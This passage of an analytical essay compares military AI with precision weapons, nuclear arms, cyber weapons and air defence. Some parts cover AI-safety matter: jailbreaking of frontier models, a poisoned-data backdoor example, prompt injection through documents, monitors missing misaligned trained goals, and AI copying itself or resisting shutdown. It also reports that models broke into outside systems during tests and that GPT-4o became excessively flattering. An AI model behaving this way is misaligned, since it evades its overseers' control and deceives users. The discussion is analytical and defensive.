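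On the available evidence, outdated data caused the error, and people were responsible for both the data and the decision to strike with so little review. AI may have contributed by making the pace possible and by giving some staff false confidence. The defence analyst Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, mainly blames the pace. He calculates that at around 500 targets a day, each target would get just under three minutes of attention. That figure assumes one team examined the targets one after another, but many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets years earlier. In Minab, this early preparation was itself a problem, because the building had since changed and there was little time to look again.

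The laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, however accurate the missile. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thinks the word "precision" is misleading. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she argues that AI targeting depends on assumptions about who counts as a threat and on large, current sets of labelled data. The US and allied militaries do not publish the details that outsiders would need to check the assumptions or the data. She also thinks it is a form of wilful ignorance to hope that technology can lift the "fog of war" by finding the important signals in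 the noise.

The Minab strike supports her point about current data, even though people rather than AI seem to have introduced the error. Her evidence on prediction is weaker. She cites an investigation of predictive policing software in which fewer than 1 per cent of predictions matched reported crimes, but forecasting a crime is much harder than recognising a building or a truck. Predictive policing is a closer comparison for military software that predicts which people are dangerous.

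A reasonable reply is that AI could catch mistakes like the one in Minab. Palantir demonstrated a tool to Air & Space Forces Magazine that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the global No Strike List of protected sites. Because that list can be out of date, commanders can add other sources, such as phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. A person would struggle to review all of that in time. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help, though she sees a tension between its speed and the need to assess carefully who is near a target.

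There is little field evidence yet. Shabibi found no sign that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and reported that harm increased. But attacks in Somalia also tripled after President Trump relaxed the targeting rules during his first term, according to The Intercept (2025). More attacks under looser rules could explain the increase in harm without AI. The military also keeps the number of Maven-assisted strikes secret, so outsiders cannot compare strikes made with and without it.

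The number of strikes matters as much as the error rate. If AI halved the share of wrong targets but let an air force attack ten times as many targets, the air force would hit five times as many wrong ones. The retired general David Deptula, who ran air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, welcomes tools that check for civilians but told the magazine that he would not use them against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war, and thinks the important ones would be far from civilians. But a Defense Department official, speaking anonymously, warned the magazine that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

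## Nuclear weapons: AI as a power to be restricted and guarded

Officials who compare AI with night vision or guided bombs want their own forces to use more of it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons leads people to ask who else might get it. People who make this comparison usually mean frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or a future *superintelligence*, which would be far better than people at almost every mental task.

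The comparison is common in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). His department wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

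### Five claims in one comparison

The comparison combines at least five claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

- AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- A country must race for it. In a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024), Graham Allison likened the contest between the United States and China to the Soviet-American struggle for nuclear superiority.
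- Governments can restrict access to it, as they restrict access to uranium and plutonium.
- Rivals can deter each other from building its most dangerous forms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a version of nuclear deterrence for this purpose.
- Treaties and inspectors can govern it.

Some of these claims conflict in practice. A country that races for AI gives its rivals a reason to race too and makes them less willing to sign a treaty.

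Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Works in the last group compare AI with nuclear power stations more than with bombs, and are the most optimistic. Because Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, her review shows how scholars use the comparison but is weak evidence of how many experts accept it.

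The claim about danger doesn't specify how the harm would occur. A nuclear explosion kills at once and somebody has to order it, whereas most of the harms that people fear from AI would build up through many uses by many people. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests nuclear winter as a closer comparison than nuclear war. It also warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

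### Nuclear controls and their AI counterparts

Supporters of the comparison can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that only nine countries have them. Colonel Rob Maness argued in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that the lessons of nuclear policy can keep people accountable for AI. The nuclear record owes something to luck, but also a great deal to physical and organisational controls that governments built up over decades.

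The most important control is the scarcity of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and weapons makers usually want about 90 per cent, which takes a large industrial plant to reach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors can weigh the material at a site, compare the result with the operator's records, and investigate if any is missing.

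The nearest AI counterpart is the advanced computer chip. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips, stop smuggling, and require features that report a chip's location. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, so controls of this kind partly exist. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that chips are a good point of control because they are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. The same researchers acknowledge two weaknesses. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run it without repeating the training.

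A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and can then make a thousand more copies, neither of which is possible with plutonium. Chip controls therefore do more to limit who can train a new frontier model than who can use an existing one. Even the limit on training may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that chips would matter less if adding computing power stopped bringing rapid advances.

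Governments also put locks on the weapons themselves. A *permissive action link* is a switch that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Many of those weapons were at allied bases, and US officials worried that someone might seize or misuse one.

An AI company has similar control over a model while it stays on the company's own servers. The company can demand a password, block certain requests, or close a customer's account. It loses these powers if it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by *fine-tuning* it, or training it a little further on new data. Researchers have discussed "Permissive Action Links for AI", but nobody has built a lock that reliably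 keeps working once an outsider can alter the model.

Under the *two-person rule*, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. AI companies can apply the rule to their most sensitive files, and Anthropic said in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. This protects against a dishonest employee but does not limit what one customer can do with the finished product. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship apparently needed nobody's approval to question a chatbot.

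The rule also depends on the two people judging independently. If each misses one mistake in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss the same mistake only one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same AI-written summary, an error in it can mislead them both, and the second person adds very little protection.

In the American system, only the president can order a nuclear launch. An aide carries the "football", a briefcase that lets the president give the order from anywhere, and the president uses a card called the "biscuit" to prove their identity. Gibbons finds only a loose counterpart in AI. The heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Unlike a nuclear strike, however, a release causes harm only later, when some of the model's many users misuse it.

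Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. A reader could draw the opposite lesson, that the state should take control of AI from companies. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has used the nuclear comparison to question a private company's power over military AI.

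All these arrangements serve what nuclear engineers call the *always/never* standard, which requires that a weapon always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. The two requirements conflict because every added lock is another part that could fail when the weapon is needed. In 1968 the United States required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in new designs be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash.

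Engineers had good reason to be strict. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and a later government review concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

An AI model that met this standard would always carry out permitted requests and never carry out forbidden ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that clever users can manipulate frontier systems. No developer can show that its model will fail less than once in a million attempts by a determined opponent. Weapons engineers can list the main things that might set off a warhead, such as heat, shock and stray current, and test each one.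 A language model accepts any text, and there are far too many possible texts to test.

Stricter training also creates an "always" problem. A model that refuses every question about explosives is useless to a bomb disposal team.

### Proving safety before the test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more energy and heating the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test.

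The question turns on a comparison of two rates. Fusion in the heated air releases energy at some rate, *G*, while the air loses energy at another rate, *L*, mainly as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists therefore needed to show that

safety factor = L / G > 1

at every temperature the air might reach. They did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately assumed a very high rate, which made *G* larger and the danger look worse. The losses still exceeded the gains. They nevertheless admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

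This is an attractive precedent for AI because the people building a dangerous technology identified a way it might destroy the world and, before testing it, did the calculation using pessimistic assumptions. Scholars in Hatz's review call a similar approach *affirmative safety*, in which a developer must show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance, and the regulator does not have to prove the system is dangerous. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first risk-analysis frameworks to American nuclear researchers of the early Cold War and argues that military AI should also meet established risk thresholds. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

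Nobody can yet do that calculation the way Bethe did. He had equations for how nuclei react and how hot air radiates, but AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts, from a model's design and training data, whether it will pursue a harmful goal. Any probability they estimate would rest largely on judgement.

Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion equivalent to about six million tonnes of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. It contributed so much that the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted, and fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. If weapons scientists could make that mistake about a material they had chosen themselves, AI developers could also overlook dangers in their own systems, so their safety cases need outside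 reviewers who look for omissions.

### Racing for a decisive advantage

The argument for a Manhattan Project for AI depends on what would happen to the country that came second. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that overturn the nuclear balance, for instance by finding every hidden submarine or intercepting every missile. If so, a one-year lead could matter more than conventional forces of any size. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

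Another objection, from AI Frontiers, is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and the first one transforms its position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. There may therefore be no point at which one side has won. OpenAI describes the beginning of the Cold War as possibly the closest historical parallel, but refers to a range of powerful new technologies in that period. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions how well the birth of nuclear weapons fits the arrival of superintelligence, although experts and officials often compare the two.

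The Manhattan Project was also organised differently from today's AI industry. The government ran it, paid for it and was its only customer, whereas private companies build frontier models, compete with each other and sell access to the public. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relays a concern of Henry Kissinger and Allison that competing firms may give too little weight to the national interest. A state programme might correct that, but it would have to take over or direct an existing industry, while the Manhattan Project created most of what it needed.

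Gibbons believes the Manhattan Project framing is one way nuclear analogies push AI policy in the wrong direction. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to that framing and to how nuclear safety compares with AI safety. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race uses up that time.

The history of the Manhattan Project is also a warning to people who want to race to superintelligence. Many scientists joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one, yet the work continued and the United States used the bombs on Japan. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

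The other warning concerns secrecy. Hatz recounts Toby Ord's (2022) study of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A country that planned to win first and work on safety afterwards would therefore have little time for it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt's national security commission said in 2021 that no comfortable historical reference captured AI's impact. But in 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang modeled an AI strategy on *mutual assured destruction*, in which each nuclear power can still retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither can gain by attacking first. Under their proposal, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI.

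Under MAIM, a state's intelligence services watch for projects that might produce superintelligence. If they find one, the state can secretly interfere with the model's training, then attack the project openly through computer networks, and finally bomb the data centre. Because each state expects the others to do this, none tries for a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think something close to this arrangement already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to make data centres more transparent, and to build them far from cities.

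The proposal addresses two dangers. A rival that builds a superintelligence might use it to dominate others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Sabotage would stop the project in either case, so the attacker need not know which outcome was more likely.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, however, MAIM requires a state to strike before anyone has attacked it. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *p* the chance that the rival's project would otherwise do serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. On a simple calculation, sabotage is worthwhile only if

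s × p × H > C

If sabotage has an even chance of success and the project has a 10 per cent chance of causing the harm, that harm must be more than 20 times as bad as the attack to justify it. Both probabilities would be guesses. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could look at the same data centre and reach opposite conclusions.

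They also doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They allow that a state might take the risk if it could plainly see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then it might be too late for sabotage to work.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to deterrence. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argue that it could prevent a race by slowing both sides down. But they see a serious weakness if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, because states could then enforce the arrangement only by threatening missile strikes. Better security would help prevent the theft of model weights, but it would also make war more likely by removing the milder options.

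### Inspectors and treaties

People who want an "IAEA for AI" often combine two kinds of nuclear inspection. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon (2026), separates them. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to detect any diversion of material in time to act. Arms control inspectors check whether countries are keeping promises to each other, for example about how many missiles they have. The AI equivalent of the IAEA's work would be to monitor how companies use computing power inside a country. Checking whether China and the United States had both stopped training larger models would be closer to arms control.

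Fujimoto and Benz describe how arms inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked alike from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so experts developed equipment that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement that trained people could check against an agreed standard. No instrument can detect an AI model's capabilities or intentions in this way. Researchers are trying to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

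Mauricio Baker (2023), one of the more hopeful scholars in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could do their job by focusing on chips, if governments develop the methods early. Inspectors might establish that a data centre was running a large training job, but they would still need another way to learn whether the finished model was dangerous.

Panda and McKeon regard politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification and expect the same for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. According to work that Hatz summarises, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. China would have similar reasons to reject an AI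 treaty that preserved American companies' lead.

Nuclear arms control is also in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still describes agreements about AI within nuclear forces as promising. In 2024, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people must keep control of launch decisions. Such narrow agreements do not cover frontier models in general. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider it more urgent for countries to govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks.

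### What a warhead cannot do

All the nuclear controls rest on the assumption that the danger comes from people who have the weapon. A warhead has no goals, does not try to escape and cannot make another warhead. Rendall and colleagues regard losing control to AI as a new risk, unlike being overtaken by a rival or triggering a war, which are familiar from earlier arms races. Developers may give a system the wrong objective, or train it in a way that produces goals they did not expect. It might then copy itself to other computers or persuade people not to switch it off. These arguments are mainly about systems more capable than today's, but they matter for the comparison because locks and guards designed to keep people away from a weapon do little to restrain the weapon itself.

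Another difference is that AI has already been released to the public. Panda and Christopher David LaRoche wrote in a Foreign Affairs essay that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments have never sold warheads to the public, so they have never had to prevent buyers from misusing them.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. In her view, critics wrongly assume that scholars want to copy nuclear policies. In the works she reviewed, scholars also borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use bold proposals from the 1940s to widen the range of ideas that people will take seriously. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a bomb. The proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under international control failed, but it shows that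 serious governments once considered giving up that much power. Differences can also be informative, as when scholars find that inspectors cannot weigh software and consider inspecting chips instead.

Her defence works well for research that tests its own comparisons. It gives less support to officials who call AI the next Manhattan Project, because they are recommending a policy that depends on the comparison being accurate. To justify a race, they have to show that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, that a rival is really pursuing it, and that the winner could control what it had built.

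## Cyber: AI as software to be secured

Anyone who obtains a computer program can copy it, and its makers can change it after delivery. The same is true of AI but not of a warhead, so some analysts prefer to compare AI with cyber operations. The comparison treats AI either as a cyber weapon, like the programs that states and criminals use to break into computers or damage them, or as military software that armed forces must protect from attackers. Officials tend to use the weapon comparison when they worry about other people's AI, and the software comparison when they are fielding their own.

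### AI as a cyber weapon

In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was worried about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos model (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He meant the term fairly literally, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker exploit them. The broader comparison concerns how such abilities spread.

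An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that cyber weapons are hard to control because they are cheap, their users can deny responsibility, and the same tools have civilian uses, so it is often unclear what counts as a weapon. The essay treats AI as even harder to contain. AI Frontiers points out that many advanced models are already easy to download, copy and modify.

Keeping a model on a company's own servers gives only partial protection. Through *distillation*, developers can put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one to imitate the answers, without stealing the strong model's weights. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 demonstration in which Stanford researchers reproduced some of a stronger model's behaviour for about $600, though they started from an existing model that someone else had paid to train. Elbaum considers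 distillation a major reason why the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Chinese firms also do their own research, and the leaderboard scores don't show how much each contributed.

States that cannot stop each other from acquiring a technology can still agree on how to use it. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and proposes a similar pledge to limit AI in influence campaigns. The precedent is weak, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* groups AI with the internet and other "non-kinetic" technologies, for which international controls have been less binding than for weapons that explode.

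The comparison fits less well on secrecy. A cyber weapon usually exploits a particular flaw, which defenders can repair once they know about it, so states keep their cyber weapons secret. An AI model works just as well after a company advertises what it does. Attribution may also be easier with AI. Anthropic was able to disrupt the Iran-linked user who was gathering information on US naval forces because the activity took place on its own service, but nobody can monitor an attacker who runs a downloaded model in this way.

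### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two earlier programs spread well beyond their targets. A security firm in Belarus identified the first, Stuxnet, in June 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It spread through USB sticks and local networks, because the plant's control system was not connected to the internet. On each computer, it checked for certain Siemens software and for motor drives from two particular manufacturers. If it found them, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the operators. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

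By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, about 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The code did almost no damage on these machines because they lacked the equipment it targeted. But its makers had lost control of it, and anyone could now study how it worked.

NotPetya was far more destructive. Russian military intelligence officers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and hid malicious code in its software updates. On 27 June 2017 the code began scrambling the disks of M.E.Doc users' computers. It spread by stealing passwords and using EternalBlue, a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue in March, but the stolen passwords let NotPetya reach patched machines too.

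Multinational companies with offices in Ukraine carried the infection abroad. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and the attack even hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The M.E.Doc attack is a good precedent for AI that many users receive from one supplier. Its victims installed an ordinary update from a company they trusted, and a military unit would likewise install a model that an attacker had tampered with before delivery. Stuxnet and NotPetya are much weaker precedents for AI that its makers have trained towards the wrong goal. Both carried out the instructions their programmers had written, though how far the code spread may have surprised the programmers.

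### Why software is a good model for AI

A guided missile changes little between its last test and its use, but an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year, and users may connect it to new data and tools in between. People who secure software are used to such changes. They expect to find new flaws after approval, and they organise their work around monitoring and repairing the system.

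They are also familiar with the danger of reusing the same software in many places. Suppose that an armed force runs 50 programs, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the force should expect one a year (50 × 0.02), and there is practically no chance that all 50 programs will fail together. If all 50 rely on one model and the fault lies in that model, the expected number of failures is still one a year, but there is now a 2 per cent chance each year that all 50 will fail at once.

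One fault in widely used software can disrupt many users at once, even without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. But when many users share the same software, one good repair can also reach them all.

### The authority to operate

The US military's main control over software is the *authority to operate* (ATO), the formal approval, based mainly on security, that a system needs before it runs on military networks. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the process:

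1. The team responsible for the system categorises it by the sensitivity of its information.
2. The team selects security requirements, or *controls*, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military systems.
3. The team and its contractors put the controls in place and collect evidence, such as scan results and rules about who has access.
4. Assessors examine the evidence, and may interview staff or inspect the system.
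5. An *authorizing official*, usually a general or a civilian of similar rank, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
6. The team monitors the system for as long as it is in use.

Contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. The authorization to operate (ATO) covers a system as particular people use it for a particular mission, so a second unit may need its own ATO for the same software. An ATO can last up to three years.

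That is a long time for software. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, compared an ATO to a snapshot of something that changes with every patch. Delay can also be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software had caused civilian deaths and recalled that critical fixes had been waiting for approval.

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) created an alternative for teams that monitor their security controls in as near to real time as possible, can respond to attacks as they happen, and build their software through an approved process. The department's chief information security officer grants the approval, which has no expiry date. Officials can revoke it if security deteriorates, if they become less willing to accept the risk, or if poor practice leads to an incident.

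The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires a qualified outsider to try to break into both the development and the operating environments within 90 days, and again every year. The team must also list the components of its software, scan the code for weaknesses, and track threats from insiders and outsiders. In return, it can release updates that stay within agreed risk limits without repeating the whole authorization process.

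The Pentagon has since tried to make this the normal approach. In September 2025 it announced a new system of continuous, automated risk management (Department of War, 2025). The Army opened Project Gatekeeper in October 2026, and officials want companies to be able to submit code and learn within minutes whether it passes (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). An Army official told reporters that the aim was not to lower security requirements.

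AI models enter this process as components. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the computers that host a model need an ATO but the model does not. The model's developers supply a security assessment and test results, which become part of the evidence for the host system. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, although the authorizing official can demand one. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance" but should consider the performance figures.

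A team could replace one language model with another that gives different advice, and the change might count as replacing a part in an approved system. Assessors may not be able to judge how the two models differ. Carroll found that some assessors ask cloud services for physical hardware documents that don't apply to them, and she expects AI to widen this gap in expertise.

### Which failures a security review finds

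The Pentagon's guide takes most of its threats from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the research organisation MITRE. Most of the threats in ATLAS start with an adversary. The table compares three failures that involve an attacker with three that can happen without one.

| Failure | What happens | What a security review contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A thief copies the model | Limits on access, encryption, logs |
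| Poisoned training data | An attacker plants examples that teach the model a harmful response | Checks on where data came from and who changed it |
| Malicious inputs | An attacker crafts an image or text that misleads the model | Input filters and simulated attacks |
| Drift | Conditions change and the model's training no longer fits them | Monitoring, if someone has decided how much error is too much |
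| Goal misspecification | The model scores well on a poor measure | Little, because nobody has tampered with anything |
| Emergent behaviour | Several approved systems react to one another in an unplanned way | A record of the connections, but no prediction of the result |

Finding a threat of the first three kinds does not guarantee a defence. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred pictures to a training set, each showing a tank with a small yellow square on its turret and labelled "truck". The model may recognise ordinary tanks and pass its tests, but miss any tank with a yellow square. The department's guide warns that such a weakness may be hard to detect. Language models have a related problem. An attacker can hide an instruction in a document, and an AI agent that reads the document may follow it, because the model receives instructions and documents in the same form.

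A security team knows to look for these attacks, but it would have had no obvious reason to stop the false report about the Chinese ship. As far as anyone has disclosed, nobody hacked the chatbot or stole a password, and the analyst was apparently using it for ordinary work. The school in Minab is a similar case. Integrity controls can show that nobody has improperly altered a record, but the record of that site was dangerous because nobody had updated it.

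Monitoring has the same limitation. The guide recommends it partly to detect deviations from a model's "expected, trained behavior". If developers trained the model on the wrong goal, its harmful behaviour is its trained behaviour, so there may be no deviation.

The Pentagon does not expect the ATO to cover all of this. The guide leaves performance to separate tests and to a toolkit for responsible AI, and it mentions bias and drift as problems for models in use. This division is sensible as long as the other tests take place and commanders do not mistake a security approval for proof that the system gives good answers. The quick green check mark that the Army wants from Gatekeeper could encourage that mistake.

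### Patching a program and retraining a model

A more basic objection to the comparison is that language models are harder to repair than ordinary software. When engineers find an ordinary bug, they can usually trace it to particular lines of code, change them, and explain why the change works. A language model's answer depends on a great many of its billions of parameters, and no line in the model contains the rule "treat a man with a hoe as armed". Developers have to train the model further on better examples and then test whether the behaviour has gone. It may have gone only in situations like those in the tests, and the new training may have changed something else.

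In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The episode supports the objection, since an update meant to improve the model introduced a fault that testing before release had not stopped. But returning to the earlier version is a standard software remedy, and the Pentagon's guide recommends packaging models so that teams can do this. It does not remove faults that the earlier version already had.

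Patches to ordinary software can also do harm, as CrowdStrike's did, and large programs can be too complicated for any one engineer to understand. AI models therefore differ from ordinary software in degree, but the difference is large. After CrowdStrike's failure, engineers could identify the faulty file and explain the crash. Developers often can't explain a model's behavior as well, so they have less reason to be confident that a fix will keep working.

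### Treating an AI agent as a possible insider

Defenders of the comparison can reply that modern security does not depend on finding every fault. Security engineers assume some flaws will remain undiscovered and some employees will misuse their legitimate access. An AI agent with the wrong goal resembles such an employee, because it already has a valid account and permission to act.

The controls for insiders work whatever the cause of the behaviour. The Pentagon's guide includes separation of duties, activity logs, an emergency shut-off and *least privilege*, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. For example, an agent that sorts maintenance requests needs to read and file them, but not to order parts or delete records. Withholding that extra access limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, its developers trained it badly, or it has misread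 a request.

On this point, security practice suits agents better than traditional weapons testing. Most weapons testing happens before fielding, but agents keep getting new tasks afterwards. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, described a more gradual approach in October 2026. His staff watch what agents do, daily and weekly, then decide which tasks the agents may do alone and which need a human in the loop (Ceder 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

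The approach has weaknesses of its own. An agent is often useful because it has wide access, so commanders will be tempted to grant more. Access limits can also fail, as they did in 2026 when several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. And they do little to prevent harm when people act on an agent's bad advice, as in the ship case.

Officials could extend the existing system to cover some of these cases. Congress has begun to write AI security requirements into defence law, and continuous approval lets officials withdraw a system that no longer meets its conditions. But in the 2025 guide, the Department of Defense still left its AI office and each system's owners to work out how often to monitor performance and how accurate a model must remain. Analysts could, for example, check a random sample of an agent's reports against the original intelligence each week. The authorizing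 official could then suspend the agent if its error rate passed a fixed limit, even if nobody had attacked it.

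## Air defence, subordinates and engines: comparisons proposed instead

Some researchers and officers think other comparisons fit AI better. One is automated air defence, which has a long record of accidents in which software helped people decide what to shoot at. Officers who expect to give AI systems broad instructions compare them with human subordinates. Several scholars of military technology say AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like any weapon.

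### Automated air defence

An air defence crew may have only a minute to identify an approaching object and shoot it down, so armed forces automated much of this work long before modern AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons that can select and attack targets on their own under set conditions: the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot missiles, and the Harpy, a drone that attacks radars.

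Air defence computers also do more of what armed forces now want from AI than a bomb's guidance system does, because they help identify an object and judge whether it is hostile. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that accidents with such systems should be the basis for judging the risks of military AI, which armed forces will also receive as software.

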